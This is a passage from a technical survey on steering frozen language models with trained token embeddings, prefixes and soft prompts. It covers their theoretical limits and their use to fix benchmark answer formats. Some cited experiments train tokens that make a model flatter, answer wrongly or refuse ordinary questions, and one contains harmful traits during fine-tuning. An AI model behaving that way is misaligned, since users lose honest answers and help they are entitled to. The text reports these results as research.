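A single token can be enough when the desired behaviour is simple. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only their input embeddings. Each training example contained a question, then a sentence asking for the kind of answer the new word named, then a reply with the intended property. Each word had 2,100 training examples, based on 700 questions, and was tested on another 100 questions. The table shows how much of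 the difference between the model's usual replies and the training replies each word reproduced. The last column shows the effect of replacing the word with the model's own longer description of it.

| Intended property | New word | Description in words |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% |
| Short | 105% | 110% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% |
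| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% |
| Average | 92% | 83% |

For the single-sentence word, 98% means that replies shrank from about 43 sentences to about two. Putting ten examples in the prompt affected this small model far less than the trained word did. But the descriptions worked nearly as well as the words on average, so most of the words seem to name things the instruct model could already do when asked. The refusal word makes the model decline ordinary questions, which is much easier than deciding which requests are harmful.

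Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues avoided the output-row problem by preventing the model from generating the new words. This works for words that only users type, but not for an end-of-turn marker, which the model must generate.

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a token's embedding without any examples of the behaviour. They took a set of definitions of a concept, replaced every mention of its name with a new token, and trained that token's input embedding to help Llama 3.1 8B Instruct predict the text. For "hallucinations" (invented answers), they used 20 paragraphs containing 102 mentions. No single embedding can make the model predict every passage exactly, so Sastre and Rosá expect training to capture what the passages have in common. Similarly, a template marker's embedding has to suit thousands of different conversations.

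The trained embedding acquired a usable meaning. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions without documents, the model invented answers 28.7% of the time by default, 21.9% when told not to generate the token's concept, and 31.2% when told to generate it. But using the ordinary word "hallucinations" in the negative instruction lowered the rate further, to 19.1%. The rate fell mostly because the model declined to answer more often, and it also gave fewer correct answers.

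The token did better on recasting, a teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's faulty sentence in corrected form. With the token, the model recast 62.3% of sentences that contained mistakes, compared with 16.7% when the prompt only named the technique. Putting all the definitions in the prompt raised this to 94.0%, but the model then also corrected 90.1% of sentences that had no mistakes, compared with 53.9% with the token. It asked the follow-up question that the prompt required in 63.1% of replies, compared with 98.0% with the token. A trained embedding can therefore produce a behaviour and, compared with definitions in the prompt, leave the model better able to follow the other instructions a chat assistant is given.

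The same method stored facts poorly. Sastre and Rosá trained a token on a 35-page article about a fictional tower in Montevideo. The model then treated the token as a famous tower in that city, but often invented its dates, heights and names.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained output rows as well, on frozen models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. Their token names an undesired trait, such as giving reckless advice. They then use it as a label while they fine-tune the model on harmful examples with LoRA, and remove it before release so that users can't type it to bring the trait back. The main results are therefore about containing bad behaviour after weight updates, and are not evidence that a token can produce chat behaviour.

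Africa and Holmes trained the token on about a thousand matched pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without. Some exercises required the model to name the trait by producing the token, so they added the output row. They also penalised rows longer than the median row in the vocabulary, because Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had found that trained embeddings could grow unusually large. In pilot tests on smaller models, dropping the penalty made little difference to how well the model recognised the trait.

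The form of the training text mattered more. Training on direct questions about the token enabled the model to recognise the trait and compare answers by it in almost every run. Training on the same pairs only as requests for an answer with that trait failed in 11 of 12 cases. A token's embedding therefore seems to acquire the uses that appear in its training text. A template marker trained on single-turn chats may likewise work poorly in later turns, even though the same vector appears there.

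### Laguna's warm-up

One developer, Poolside, has trained only embeddings in a model that was not yet an assistant, to prepare for training the weights. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two programming models, with 225.8 billion and 33.4 billion parameters. Poolside added new tokens to both for assistant turns, reasoning and tool calls. Their embeddings started at random values and stayed unchanged through pretraining. The next stage, on about 60 billion tokens of chat, reasoning and programming data, was the first to use these new tokens.

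The smaller model could be trained despite this, but training the larger one became unstable. Gradients spiked, and some experts, the sub-networks that divide up the model's work, stopped contributing. Poolside attributes the instability to the mismatch between the new rows and the ordinary ones. It addressed this by starting each new row at the average of the embeddings of the pieces that spell the token's name, then training only the input embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps before full training. Poolside found that this gave the most stable training and the fewest formatting errors in tool calls from the start.

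The warm-up is close to row-only training, but it left all 100,352 rows trainable in both the input and output tables. The report gives no scores for the model after those 100 steps alone, so it's unclear whether the model could already hold a conversation. It also doesn't separate the benefit of the warm-up from that of the better starting values. It shows that a mismatch in a few input rows can disturb a very large network, and that briefly training the embeddings and output layer can help fix this.

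### What this implies for a base model

No published experiment appears to have trained only the embeddings of a base model's chat-template tokens and then measured how well the model chats. The rest of this section is inferred from the most closely related studies.

Whether row-only training works depends heavily on the base model's pretraining data. It has a good chance of working on Olmo 3, which has already learned from assistant conversations without turn markers. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it might stop the gibberish that *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports for the chat template, but that alone wouldn't make the model a good assistant.

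The amount of information that fits into an embedding row is probably not the main obstacle. Sastre and Rosá cite experiments in which a single trained vector makes a frozen model reproduce a long text word for word. According to one paper's title, the text was 1,568 tokens long, which is longer than the 1,011-token URIAL prompt. But reciting a prompt is different from acting on it. The URIAL prompt supplies keys and values at about a thousand positions, while a marker supplies them at only one position each time it occurs. Ordinary prompt tuning, which is also restricted to the input layer, failed on Llama 2 in tests by Zhou and colleagues, possibly because of poor settings.

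A useful experiment would start from a base model without deliberately added instruction data, such as OLMo-7B-Feb2024. It would compare trained marker rows with untrained ones, plain-text turn labels, the URIAL prompt, and a soft prompt with the same number of parameters. All conditions would need the same decoding settings, and the end marker's output row would need to be trainable. The test conversations should have several turns, because URIAL did worst on multi-turn conversations, and markers that recur before every reply might have an advantage there.

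## Why a frozen model limits what added vectors can do

Added vectors affect a conversation only through their keys and values, which limits what they can change. A short calculation for a single attention head shows how.

### How a prefix changes one attention head

Without a prefix, the head's output at a given position is o = Σ aⱼvⱼ. The weight aⱼ is exp(sⱼ)/Z, where sⱼ is the score of text token j and Z is the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the text. A prefix adds m more pairs, with scores rᵢ and values uᵢ. If Z_P is the sum of exp(rᵢ), the softmax now divides by Z + Z_P, and the prefix receives the share

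α = Z_P / (Z + Z_P).

The numerator for each text token stays the same while the denominator grows, so every text weight shrinks from aⱼ to (1 − α)aⱼ. The new output is

o′ = (1 − α)·o + Σ αᵢuᵢ,

where αᵢ = exp(rᵢ)/(Z + Z_P), and the αᵢ add up to α. The head blends its old output with an average of the prefix's values. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) uses an earlier form of this formula and treats the share as a gate.

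α depends on the competing text. If all scores are equal, ten prefix vectors beside 100 text tokens get 10/110 of the attention, or 9.1%. Beside 10,000 tokens they get 0.1%. Restoring their share to 9.1% would require exp(r) to be 100 times as large for each prefix vector, which is a score advantage of ln 100, or about 4.6. But with that same advantage beside only 100 tokens, the prefix would get 91% of the attention, leaving 9% for the text.

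| Prefix scores | Share beside 100 tokens | Share beside 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the text's | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Higher by 4.6 | 90.9% | 9.1% |

Attention scores vary widely in practice, so a long text dilutes the prefix only to the extent that it increases the softmax denominator. Prefix scores also depend on the query, so training can make them higher at some positions than at others. LLaMA-Adapter avoids dilution from long texts by applying a separate softmax to the prefix scores and scaling the result with a learned gate.

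### What a prefix cannot change within a layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived two limits from this formula. First, a prefix shrinks the attention weight of every text token by the same factor, so a head that gives one token twice as much attention as another will still do so with any prefix. Second, a prefix of one vector can only push the head's output towards one fixed value, and the text affects only how strong the push is. Updating the model's weights avoids both limits, because changing the query and key matrices changes the scores between text tokens.

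A longer prefix can push an attention head's output in more directions, up to one per vector. In the 7-billion-parameter model each head outputs 128 numbers, so 128 suitable prefix vectors could in principle push the output in any direction. But Petrov and colleagues found that attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input, so the direction of the push varied little. They suspect a conflict in training, because each vector has to both attract attention through its key and set the direction through its value. This conflict is less of a problem if a developer trains keys and values as separate numbers.

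In one experiment, a very small transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a one-vector prefix instead gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not make it attend to the largest first.

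A second model was trained equally on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. When nothing indicated which task to do, it performed one more or less at random. A prefix for each task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. The model already had the attention patterns for all four tasks, so the fixed shift from the prefix was enough to select one.

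Prefixes could also combine skills. In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a ten-vector prefix reached 93% accuracy on sorting the digits and then adding one, a combination the model had never done. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs (3, 5, 3 becomes 2, 1, 2), which requires comparing every digit with every other. A rank-1 LoRA on the feed-forward networks of a four-layer model reached 92% on this counting task, while a 12-vector prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%.

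Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes and prompts can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but can't teach a completely new one. They leave open how far this applies to large language models, which have far more skills to combine. There is also no proof for the counting result, so poor training could explain part of the failure.

### Deeper networks

The limit on relative attention applies when the text's vectors entering a layer are the same with and without a prefix. In a deep network, this is true only of the first layer, because a prefix in layer 1 changes that layer's outputs, which changes the queries and keys of layer 2.

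Petrov and colleagues analyzed how a prefix affects later layers in the case of two attention layers with nothing between them. The prefix adds terms to the second layer's attention score for a pair of positions, and each term depends on the content of only one of the two. The prefix can therefore make later layers attend more to certain kinds of token, but it cannot add a new rule for how the contents of two positions interact, whereas a weight update can. The feed-forward networks in a real model complicate the effect, and for those the paper offers arguments and small experiments but no proof.

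*PrefixMemory-Tuning* disputes that fixed attention patterns explain why prefixes do badly on large models. The paper trains a prefix on Llama-2-7B-chat, removes the prefix's share from the final layer's attention and rescales the rest. The resulting attention maps for two example inputs differ greatly from the original model's.

Another comparison measured how much training changed internal vectors in the 18th layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using a similarity measure on which 1 means no change. The similarity was 0.998 for LoRA and 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796 for prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 positions. These scores are weaker evidence about attention, because a prefix that adds different amounts of its own values at different positions would lower the similarity even if relative attention stayed fixed.

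The two findings are compatible, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* makes clear. Petrov and colleagues proved that, for given inputs to a layer, a prefix in that layer leaves relative attention there unchanged. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* measured the last layer, whose inputs had already passed through many layers with prefixes. Its maps show that prefixes can alter attention patterns in a deep model. They don't show that a prefix can produce whatever pattern a task needs, since a large change may not be useful.

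### The trade-off between prefix and input

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* attributes the limit instead to α, the prefix's share of attention. A prefix that is long relative to the text takes attention away from the user's input, while a relatively short one has little effect. The paper proposes moving the prefix out of the softmax, so that the text keeps its full attention. Each head then adds φ(q)ᵀM to its output, where φ is a fixed function of the query and M is a trained matrix.

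The table gives accuracy for Llama-2-7B-chat, an instruct model, after training on one example of each possible answer.

| Task | Possible answers | Prefix | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a comment | 28 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 45.2% |
| Questions about dates | 6 | 21.3% | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 14 | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.7% |

On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prefixes trailed LoRA by only 6 to 9 points. The trade-off follows from the formula for α, but these scores don't establish that it caused the poor results, because the new method both moves the added vectors out of the softmax and replaces them with a more flexible matrix. It trains 16.9 million parameters in the Llama model, about twice as many as the 32-position prefix. A more direct test would vary the input length and check whether the prefix's accuracy falls as α does. The new method is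 also closer to a weight update than to a prompt, because each head computes a new trained function of every token's query.

### Datasets that no prompt can fit

Some limits hold however long the prompt is. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proved that, for a single transformer layer, there are two-example datasets that no soft prompt can fit exactly.

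Both examples have two tokens and end with the same one, x₀, but require different outputs there. Let Aᵢ be the attention output at x₀ in example i without a prompt, and tᵢ the attention output that would produce the correct answer. With a prompt, the blending formula requires

tᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)Aᵢ + αᵢp,

where p is the average of the prompt's values, weighted by attention. Since x₀ produces the same query in both examples, p is the same in both. Solving for p gives

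p = [tᵢ − (1 − αᵢ)Aᵢ] / αᵢ.

In example 1, p must therefore point between t₁ and −A₁, and in example 2 it must point between t₂ and −A₂. Wang and colleagues choose the other two tokens so that these ranges of directions don't overlap. A longer prompt doesn't help, since it can only change p and the shares αᵢ.

The theorem applies when the feed-forward network can produce the required outputs, the query, key and value matrices have full rank, and the two examples still differ after attention. The vectors must also be wide enough for the construction, and a width of four is enough if the feed-forward network is invertible. The proof covers one layer without the usual normalisation step, and Wang and colleagues describe an extension to several layers as future work.

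They also trained prompts on three such datasets with vectors of width 10. Beyond a certain prompt length, adding vectors stopped reducing the error. A small LoRA on the feed-forward network brought the error below 10⁻¹⁰.

Chat has a similar structure at the line break before a ChatML reply. In the first layer, that token has the same query in every conversation, apart from any effect of position, so a prefix contributes the same average p to it whatever the user asked. In later layers, the token's representation already contains information about the question, so its queries differ between conversations and the one-layer proof no longer applies.

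Another of their theorems shows that, for a single layer of width d and any n smaller than d, there is a dataset of n examples that can't be fitted with fewer than n prompt vectors, or nd numbers. LoRA can fit n examples with a parameter count that also grows in proportion to nd, if the feed-forward network has at least n hidden units. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that LoRA needs far fewer parameters than a prompt, though a prompt may need more than nd.

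For transformers with several layers, Wang and colleagues show only that if the output of every attention block and feed-forward network changes by less than its input does, different inputs always produce different output vectors, whatever the prompt. This limit matters little for text, because a language model can choose the same word from two different vectors.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves two limits on how many input–output pairs a prompt can make a transformer memorise, whatever the model's weights and number of layers. The number grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. It also has a ceiling that a longer prompt cannot raise. The ceiling depends on the model's weights and on how large the prompt vectors may be, and beyond it the fraction of possible answer sets that a prompt can produce falls exponentially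 as pairs are added.

These results concern arbitrary answers, where knowing one doesn't help predict the next. A chat prompt has much less to store, because a base model already associates many questions with suitable replies.

### Models that a prompt can steer anywhere

Other theorems seem to contradict these limits. Wang and colleagues also proved that, for any chosen accuracy, a transformer exists that can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function of limited steepness, given the right soft prompt. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), a later paper by Petrov's group, shows that a single attention head with a prefix can approximate any continuous function, while sequence-to-sequence functions need a number of layers proportional to the sequence length.

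The proof by Wang and colleagues shows why the universality and impossibility theorems can both be true. It divides the possible inputs and outputs into a finite grid, so that there are finitely many functions between them, and gives each function a number. The prompt encodes the number of the desired function, and the weights are built to decode it and compute that function. With ten possible inputs and ten possible outputs, there are 10¹⁰ functions, and a ten-digit prompt can select any of them, but only because the frozen network can already compute them all. Universality requires only that some transformer can be steered this way, so it can hold even though a given single layer cannot be prompted to fit every dataset.

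Petrov and colleagues also describe a construction in which one trained vector stores a reply for each word in the vocabulary, and the network looks up the reply to the user's word. With a vocabulary of V words, the vector can specify any of the Vⱽ possible mappings from words to replies, while one written token can select from only V of them. They note that real models don't work like this, and that a developer who already had a table of every correct reply wouldn't need training.

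The required prompt can also be impractically large. Meyer and colleagues calculated that one published construction would need more than 10^(10^640) numbers to memorise two pairs of two-token sequences. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) adds that training may be unable to find a prefix even when one has been proven to exist.

Specially built weights are not always necessary. Hsu and Lai (*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, 2026) proved that a single attention layer with random weights can almost surely be prompted to approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. Each prompt vector stores a sample input and its correct output. For a new input, attention averages the stored outputs, giving the most weight to the samples nearest that input.

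This doesn't conflict with the limits on relative attention, because the input is a single token with no other text to attend to. The construction also drives α close to 1, so the prompt almost entirely replaces what the head would have computed. A prompt can therefore turn a head into nearly any function of the current token, but the frozen weights still determine how the head relates the tokens of a text to one another. The number of prompt vectors needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions in which the input varies. For functions of limited steepness, Hsu and Lai's error bound implies that halving the error takes about 3 times as many prompt vectors in one dimension and 64 times as many in ten.

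Written prompts have stricter limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that no transformer with fixed weights can solve every task through written prompts of reasonable length. They also found that when a prompt is much longer than the task, the model will very probably give the same answer to all questions of equal length that end in the same token. This resembles how the text is crowded out when α is close to 1.

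### The Bayesian account

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain the limits of prompting in terms of what the model expects rather than how attention works. Pretraining data comes from many sources, or tasks. A model that predicts such data as well as possible behaves as if it kept a probability for each task and updated it with every token:

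p(next | text) = Σ p(next | text, task) · p(task | text),

where the sum runs over the tasks. A prompt is extra evidence at the start of the text. It can make the model nearly certain of one task from pretraining. It can't give weight to a task that had no probability to begin with, and it often can't leave the model divided between exactly two tasks.

Genewein and colleagues tested this on coin flips, where they could calculate the ideal prediction. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips, each from a new coin whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor for these sequences estimates the chance of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2).

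The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A written prompt of six flips contains too little evidence to produce that estimate. One head and five tails gives 2/8, or 25%, and six tails gives 12.5%. A soft prompt of six vectors matched the ideal predictor in both a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network. The vectors put the network into an internal state that no six flips could produce.

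The second target was a mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, with each sequence equally likely to come from either. After six heads and four tails, the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the other, so the ideal prediction is about 76% heads. The pretrained predictor gives 7/12, or 58%. Prompting with real flips can't fix this, because flips make the predictor put more weight on one range of probabilities, while the target needs two separate peaks, at 20% and 80%.

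The Bayesian argument strictly covers only prompts made of real coin flips, but soft prompts also improved predictions on the mixture without reaching the ideal, even when lengthened from 6 to 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached the ideal in the transformer.

Soft prompts can do more than select among learned tasks, because they can also improve the predictions of an untrained network, which has no learned skills to bring out. In one test, a soft prompt made a transformer with random weights predict the two-coin mixture nearly as well as possible for the 50 flips covered by the prompt's training, but the predictions quickly got worse after that. This result fits the theorem by Hsu and Lai, though Genewein and colleagues consider the limits of the effect unclear. The transformer in these experiments had only one layer, which is another reason for caution about applying the results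 to large models.

On this account, a base model should be easiest to prompt into acting as a chat assistant if its pretraining text contained something close to the desired assistant, as Olmo 3's did. The account is less helpful for deciding which behaviours would be new to a large model, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody has a full list of the tasks in pretraining data and large models can combine those tasks in complicated ways.

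### Three causes of failure

When a soft prompt or prefix performs poorly, the frozen model may lack the capabilities the task requires, the prompt may have too few vectors, or training may have missed a good solution. It helps to know which, because each cause has a different remedy.

No prompt of practical length will work if the frozen layers don't perform a computation that the task needs. The clearest cases are the one-layer sorting model and the two-example datasets. A typical sign is that training error stops falling as the prompt gets longer, while a small LoRA trained on the same data succeeds. In a large model, this pattern is suggestive but not conclusive, because longer prompts can also be harder to train.

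If a prompt has too few vectors, performance should keep improving as the developer adds more. The theorem by Meyer and colleagues implies that doubling the prompt's length can at most double the number of arbitrary pairs memorised. Extra vectors also take more attention from the text, so lengthening a prompt can do harm even when it is too short to hold the necessary information.

Failed optimisation means that a good prompt exists but training doesn't find it. Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best written prompt is NP-hard, so no known method is both fast and certain to succeed. Gradient descent on soft prompts avoids the search over words but isn't guaranteed to succeed either. In experiments reported in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024), Li and Liang's extra training network helped prefix-tuning considerably, because it makes each position's key and value share structure.

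The low prefix scores in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* may be partly due to a low learning rate. On the emotion and date tasks, the prefix scored only a few points better than guessing. The paper gives a single learning rate of 0.00002 and 4,000 training steps. The optimiser typically changes each number by at most about the learning rate per step, so each number in the prefix could change by only about 0.08 over the whole run. That may be too little, since added vectors usually need much higher learning rates than weight updates do.

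A written prompt that works gives a more decisive test. If a soft prompt of the same length does worse on the same data, training has failed, since the soft prompt could have been set to the written prompt's token embeddings. If only a shorter soft prompt does worse, it may have too few vectors, but the written prompt has already shown that the frozen model can do the task.

This test helps explain why prompt tuning failed on Llama 2 in the Aligner experiments. Llama-2-7B answers ordinary questions well with the URIAL prompt, so a missing ability in the frozen model can't explain a complete failure there. The soft prompt must have been too short or badly trained. Any of these three causes could explain the smaller gaps that remain on difficult instructions and long tasks.

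## Formatting and knowing when to stop

A base model can give the right answer and still score zero on a benchmark because it writes the answer in the wrong form or keeps writing after it. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) corrected much of this problem by training ten vectors. Their experiments provide direct evidence about base models, which most work on template tokens could not.

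### A correct answer that scores zero

GSM8K's scoring program looks for the final answer after four hash signs. A blog post by Erkan shows a base model's response to a problem in which Mimi picks up two dozen seashells, Kyle finds twice as many as Mimi, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. The model correctly calculated 24, 48 and then 16, but it never wrote the hash signs and didn't stop. It repeated the question, gave the answer as 8, worked through an explanation that arrived at 16 again, and started the question a third time.

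With ten trained vectors in front of the question, the model wrote three short calculations followed by "#### 16". The calculations contained the double angle brackets that mark arithmetic in GSM8K's solutions, so the vectors made the model copy the dataset's style of working as well as its answer line.

*No Second Run* (2026), an account of pretraining a 30-billion-parameter model, traces a similar tendency to run on to flaws in the training data. Given only the heading "New Example:", an early version of the model produced an endless series of nearly identical division problems, because its developers had generated synthetic training data with prompts that varied too little. When asked for a dinner recommendation, the model wrote a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense, then answered it. That pattern came from a poorly filtered set of questions and answers.

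In both cases the model was continuing a kind of document it had seen many times. The developers changed the data. A soft prompt instead leaves the tendency in the weights and makes a different kind of document more probable. Stopping should be fairly easy to teach this way if the training answers end with the model's end-of-text token. Unlike a newly added end-of-turn marker, that token already has a trained output row, so the vectors only have to raise its probability at the end of an answer.

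### Ten vectors and 80 steps

Erkan and colleagues tested seven models on seven datasets. For each dataset, they froze the model and trained ten vectors on the training questions for 80 steps, then used the vectors on the test questions. Training used about 640 examples, eight per step, and took about a minute and a half for a 7-billion-parameter model. Some datasets required the model to copy one of the listed options with its letter, as in "A. Berlin". Others required hash signs, a short phrase or an answer in LaTeX.

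They scored knowledge and format separately, using different tests for the two kinds of question.

| Score | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge accuracy | The model gives the correct option the highest likelihood | A judge finds the correct answer anywhere in the output |
| Format following | The output exactly matches one of the options | A judge finds the output in the required form |

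The judge was another language model, Qwen3-32B, whose instructions the researchers designed against examples that people had validated.

Format following rose to between 90% and 100%, while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. Format following levelled off after about 40 steps for multiple-choice formats and about 80 for open-ended ones.

A model's score on a benchmark that requires both a correct answer and the right format can rise substantially without any gain in knowledge. If the model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and uses the right format in a share F of its replies, and the two are independent, its score is K × F. With K at 60% and F at 5%, the model scores 3%. Raising F to 95% brings the score to 57%.

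### What the knowledge score can miss

The flat knowledge score is good evidence that the vectors mainly taught format, but the scoring favors models that ramble. The judge marks an output correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, so the seashell response counts as correct even though it also gives 8. A model that answers the same question three times has three chances to be right. Tuning removes the extra chances by making the model stop, so the model's knowledge could have improved slightly even though the score stayed flat.

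Erkan and colleagues chose ten vectors and 80 training steps to leave too little capacity for learning new knowledge. Using few vectors doesn't guarantee this by itself. Morris and colleagues raised an instruct model's GSM8K score by 15 points by training only 13 numbers, though they changed the weights and used reinforcement learning. The short training run and separate test questions are better safeguards, because seeing 640 trivia questions will rarely teach a model the answers to different ones.

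For multiple-choice questions, the knowledge score also depends on how the researcher presents the options. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares printing all the options and scoring their letters with scoring each answer as a direct continuation of the question. The model needs to see the options when a question begins "Which of the following", while direct continuation suits an unfinished sentence. Models did worse in the format that didn't suit the task, and even ten worked examples often failed to close the gap, so a low knowledge score can be partly a format problem.

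Restricting the model's choices can hide formatting failures. When Janusko and colleagues removed the written instructions from their rating task, they took whichever digit from 1 to 5 the model gave the highest probability. This guarantees a valid rating even if the model would have written something else. It's a reasonable way to measure judgement, but a chat assistant has to produce a valid answer without that restriction. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, scores 34 models separately on factual accuracy and correct formatting.

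### Comparison with written prompts

Erkan and colleagues compared soft prompts with two written prompts. The zero-shot prompt contained the benchmark's usual instructions and the question, and the few-shot prompt added three questions with answers from the training set. With these prompts, the base models' exact-match scores were near zero on most benchmarks. Soft prompts did significantly better than both written prompts and also improved the formatting of post-trained models.

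The comparison favours soft prompts in two ways. They learned from about 640 examples, more than 200 times as many as the few-shot prompt contained. Some few-shot failures may also occur because the model keeps writing after its answer, since the obvious continuation of three questions with answers is a fourth question. Evaluation software can prevent this without any training by cutting the output at a string such as "Question:". With that rule, the seashell response would have ended after its first, correct calculation and would have lacked only the hash signs.

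Results from Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that short written prompts can do much better than near zero. Without adaptation, none of their three base models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The best programs at the shortest lengths were mostly written prompts. Ten vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model take about 150 times as many bits as the 4,358-bit program.

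Soft prompts probably have an advantage over a few worked examples. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) reports that they consistently beat worked examples on all three tasks it tested. For formatting, the size of the advantage depends on the number of examples and on whether the software cuts off extra text.

### Predicting which base model will do best

A developer may train many candidate base models and want to know which would be best after post-training without post-training them all. Near-zero scores can rank the models incorrectly. Suppose model A can solve 70% of the problems but formats 1% of its replies correctly, while model B can solve 50% and formats 3% correctly. A scores 0.7% and B scores 1.5%, so the weaker model ranks first. If both format 95% of their replies correctly, A scores 66.5% and B scores 47.5%, which puts them in the right order.

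Erkan and colleagues ranked the base models under each kind of prompt and counted how many swaps of neighbouring models would turn that ranking into the models' ranking after post-training. Soft prompts predicted the post-trained ranking more reliably than written prompts did. The blog post, whose plots only approximate those in the paper, shows about 11 swaps for a ranking based on near-zero scores. Seven models allow at most 21 swaps and a random order averages 10.5, so that ranking was about as good as chance.

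Beating the written prompts was an easy test because many of their scores were so close to zero that the sorting program defaulted to alphabetical order. A harder test would compare soft prompts with a method that gives usable scores, such as likelihood ranking on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

Soft prompts also left the smallest gap between base and post-trained models. Erkan describes the scores as comparable, but this doesn't mean the base models were equally capable. Post-trained models also lose points to formatting, so the fairest comparison would give both versions a soft prompt.

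Choosing between versions of one model may be harder than ranking seven different models. *No Second Run* compares 23 checkpoints from a single pretraining run before and after a little fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.796 for 13 early checkpoints and 0.438 for 10 later ones. One early checkpoint rose from sixth place to first after fine-tuning. The two rankings used different benchmarks, and each checkpoint was fine-tuned only once, so chance and the choice of tests explain some of the disagreement. The scores before fine-tuning came from ordinary prompts, and scores from soft prompts might have predicted the fine-tuned order better.

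The same base model's scores also varied widely between likelihood scoring, prompts with examples and prompts without them, so the developers used its best score from the available methods on each benchmark. This takes little extra work and reduces the penalty for an unfamiliar format, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Fixing the format won't help if the benchmark measures the wrong ability. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found that base models' accuracy on knowledge tests correlated only weakly with their post-trained performance on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. They had more success asking base models to recognise the better of two responses of similar length, one that met every requirement and one that broke some. On complex instructions, the share of pairs a base model judged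 correctly correlated at 0.91 with its instruct version's performance. This method needs no training, and the base model doesn't have to write a usable answer.

### One soft prompt for one format

Each soft prompt in these experiments learned the format of a single benchmark. The GSM8K prompt was trained only on school mathematics problems with answers after hash signs, so its training included no examples of text that should omit them, such as a letter or a recipe. A chat assistant has to work out the format from each request, which may call for a table, one word or valid JSON.

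Following format instructions in general seems to take far more information than learning one fixed format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check, such as a length limit. Their base models needed programs of slightly more than 10⁷ bits (about 1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores, which is about 15 times the size of the ten-vector prompt. For the post-trained versions, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits made little difference. All these sizes are upper bounds.

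The benchmark results show that a few vectors can teach a base model one form of answer without measurably changing its knowledge. They don't show that the same vectors could handle every form a user might request, so they support a narrower conclusion than Aligner's claim that form is separate from knowledge.

### Counting vectors to measure distance

If ten vectors are enough to fix a model's format, the format was presumably close to something the model could already do. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses this idea to measure how easily an input could bring out a worrying ability, before anyone discovers a prompt that does so. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that ordinary scores are not enough because a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical until someone tries to train the model.

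Let L(M, D, n) be the lowest loss that model M reaches on task data D with n trained vectors. Nordby defines the conditional distance to a behaviour as the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss down to a chosen threshold T:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }.

By this measure, Erkan and colleagues' results show that the benchmark formats were at most ten vectors away, if the threshold is the level of format following they reached. We can't tell from these results whether one vector would have been enough.

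When there is no natural threshold, Nordby looks for the point where another vector stops helping, which he calls conditional saturation:

S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n+1) ≤ ε },

where ε is the smallest improvement that counts. The published formula has the two losses in the opposite order, which must be a mistake. If the first vector lowers the loss, L(M, D, 1) − L(M, D, 0) is negative and therefore below ε, so S would be zero however much further vectors helped.

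The loss can level off while it is still high, so a plateau doesn't mean the training worked. In one task, Nordby trained vectors to make Pythia 410M, a base model with 410 million parameters, predict the token eight places ahead instead of the next one. One vector cut the loss from 12.3 to 7.48, but 64 vectors only brought it to 7.10, and the sample predictions showed no obvious pattern.

### Repeating a phrase

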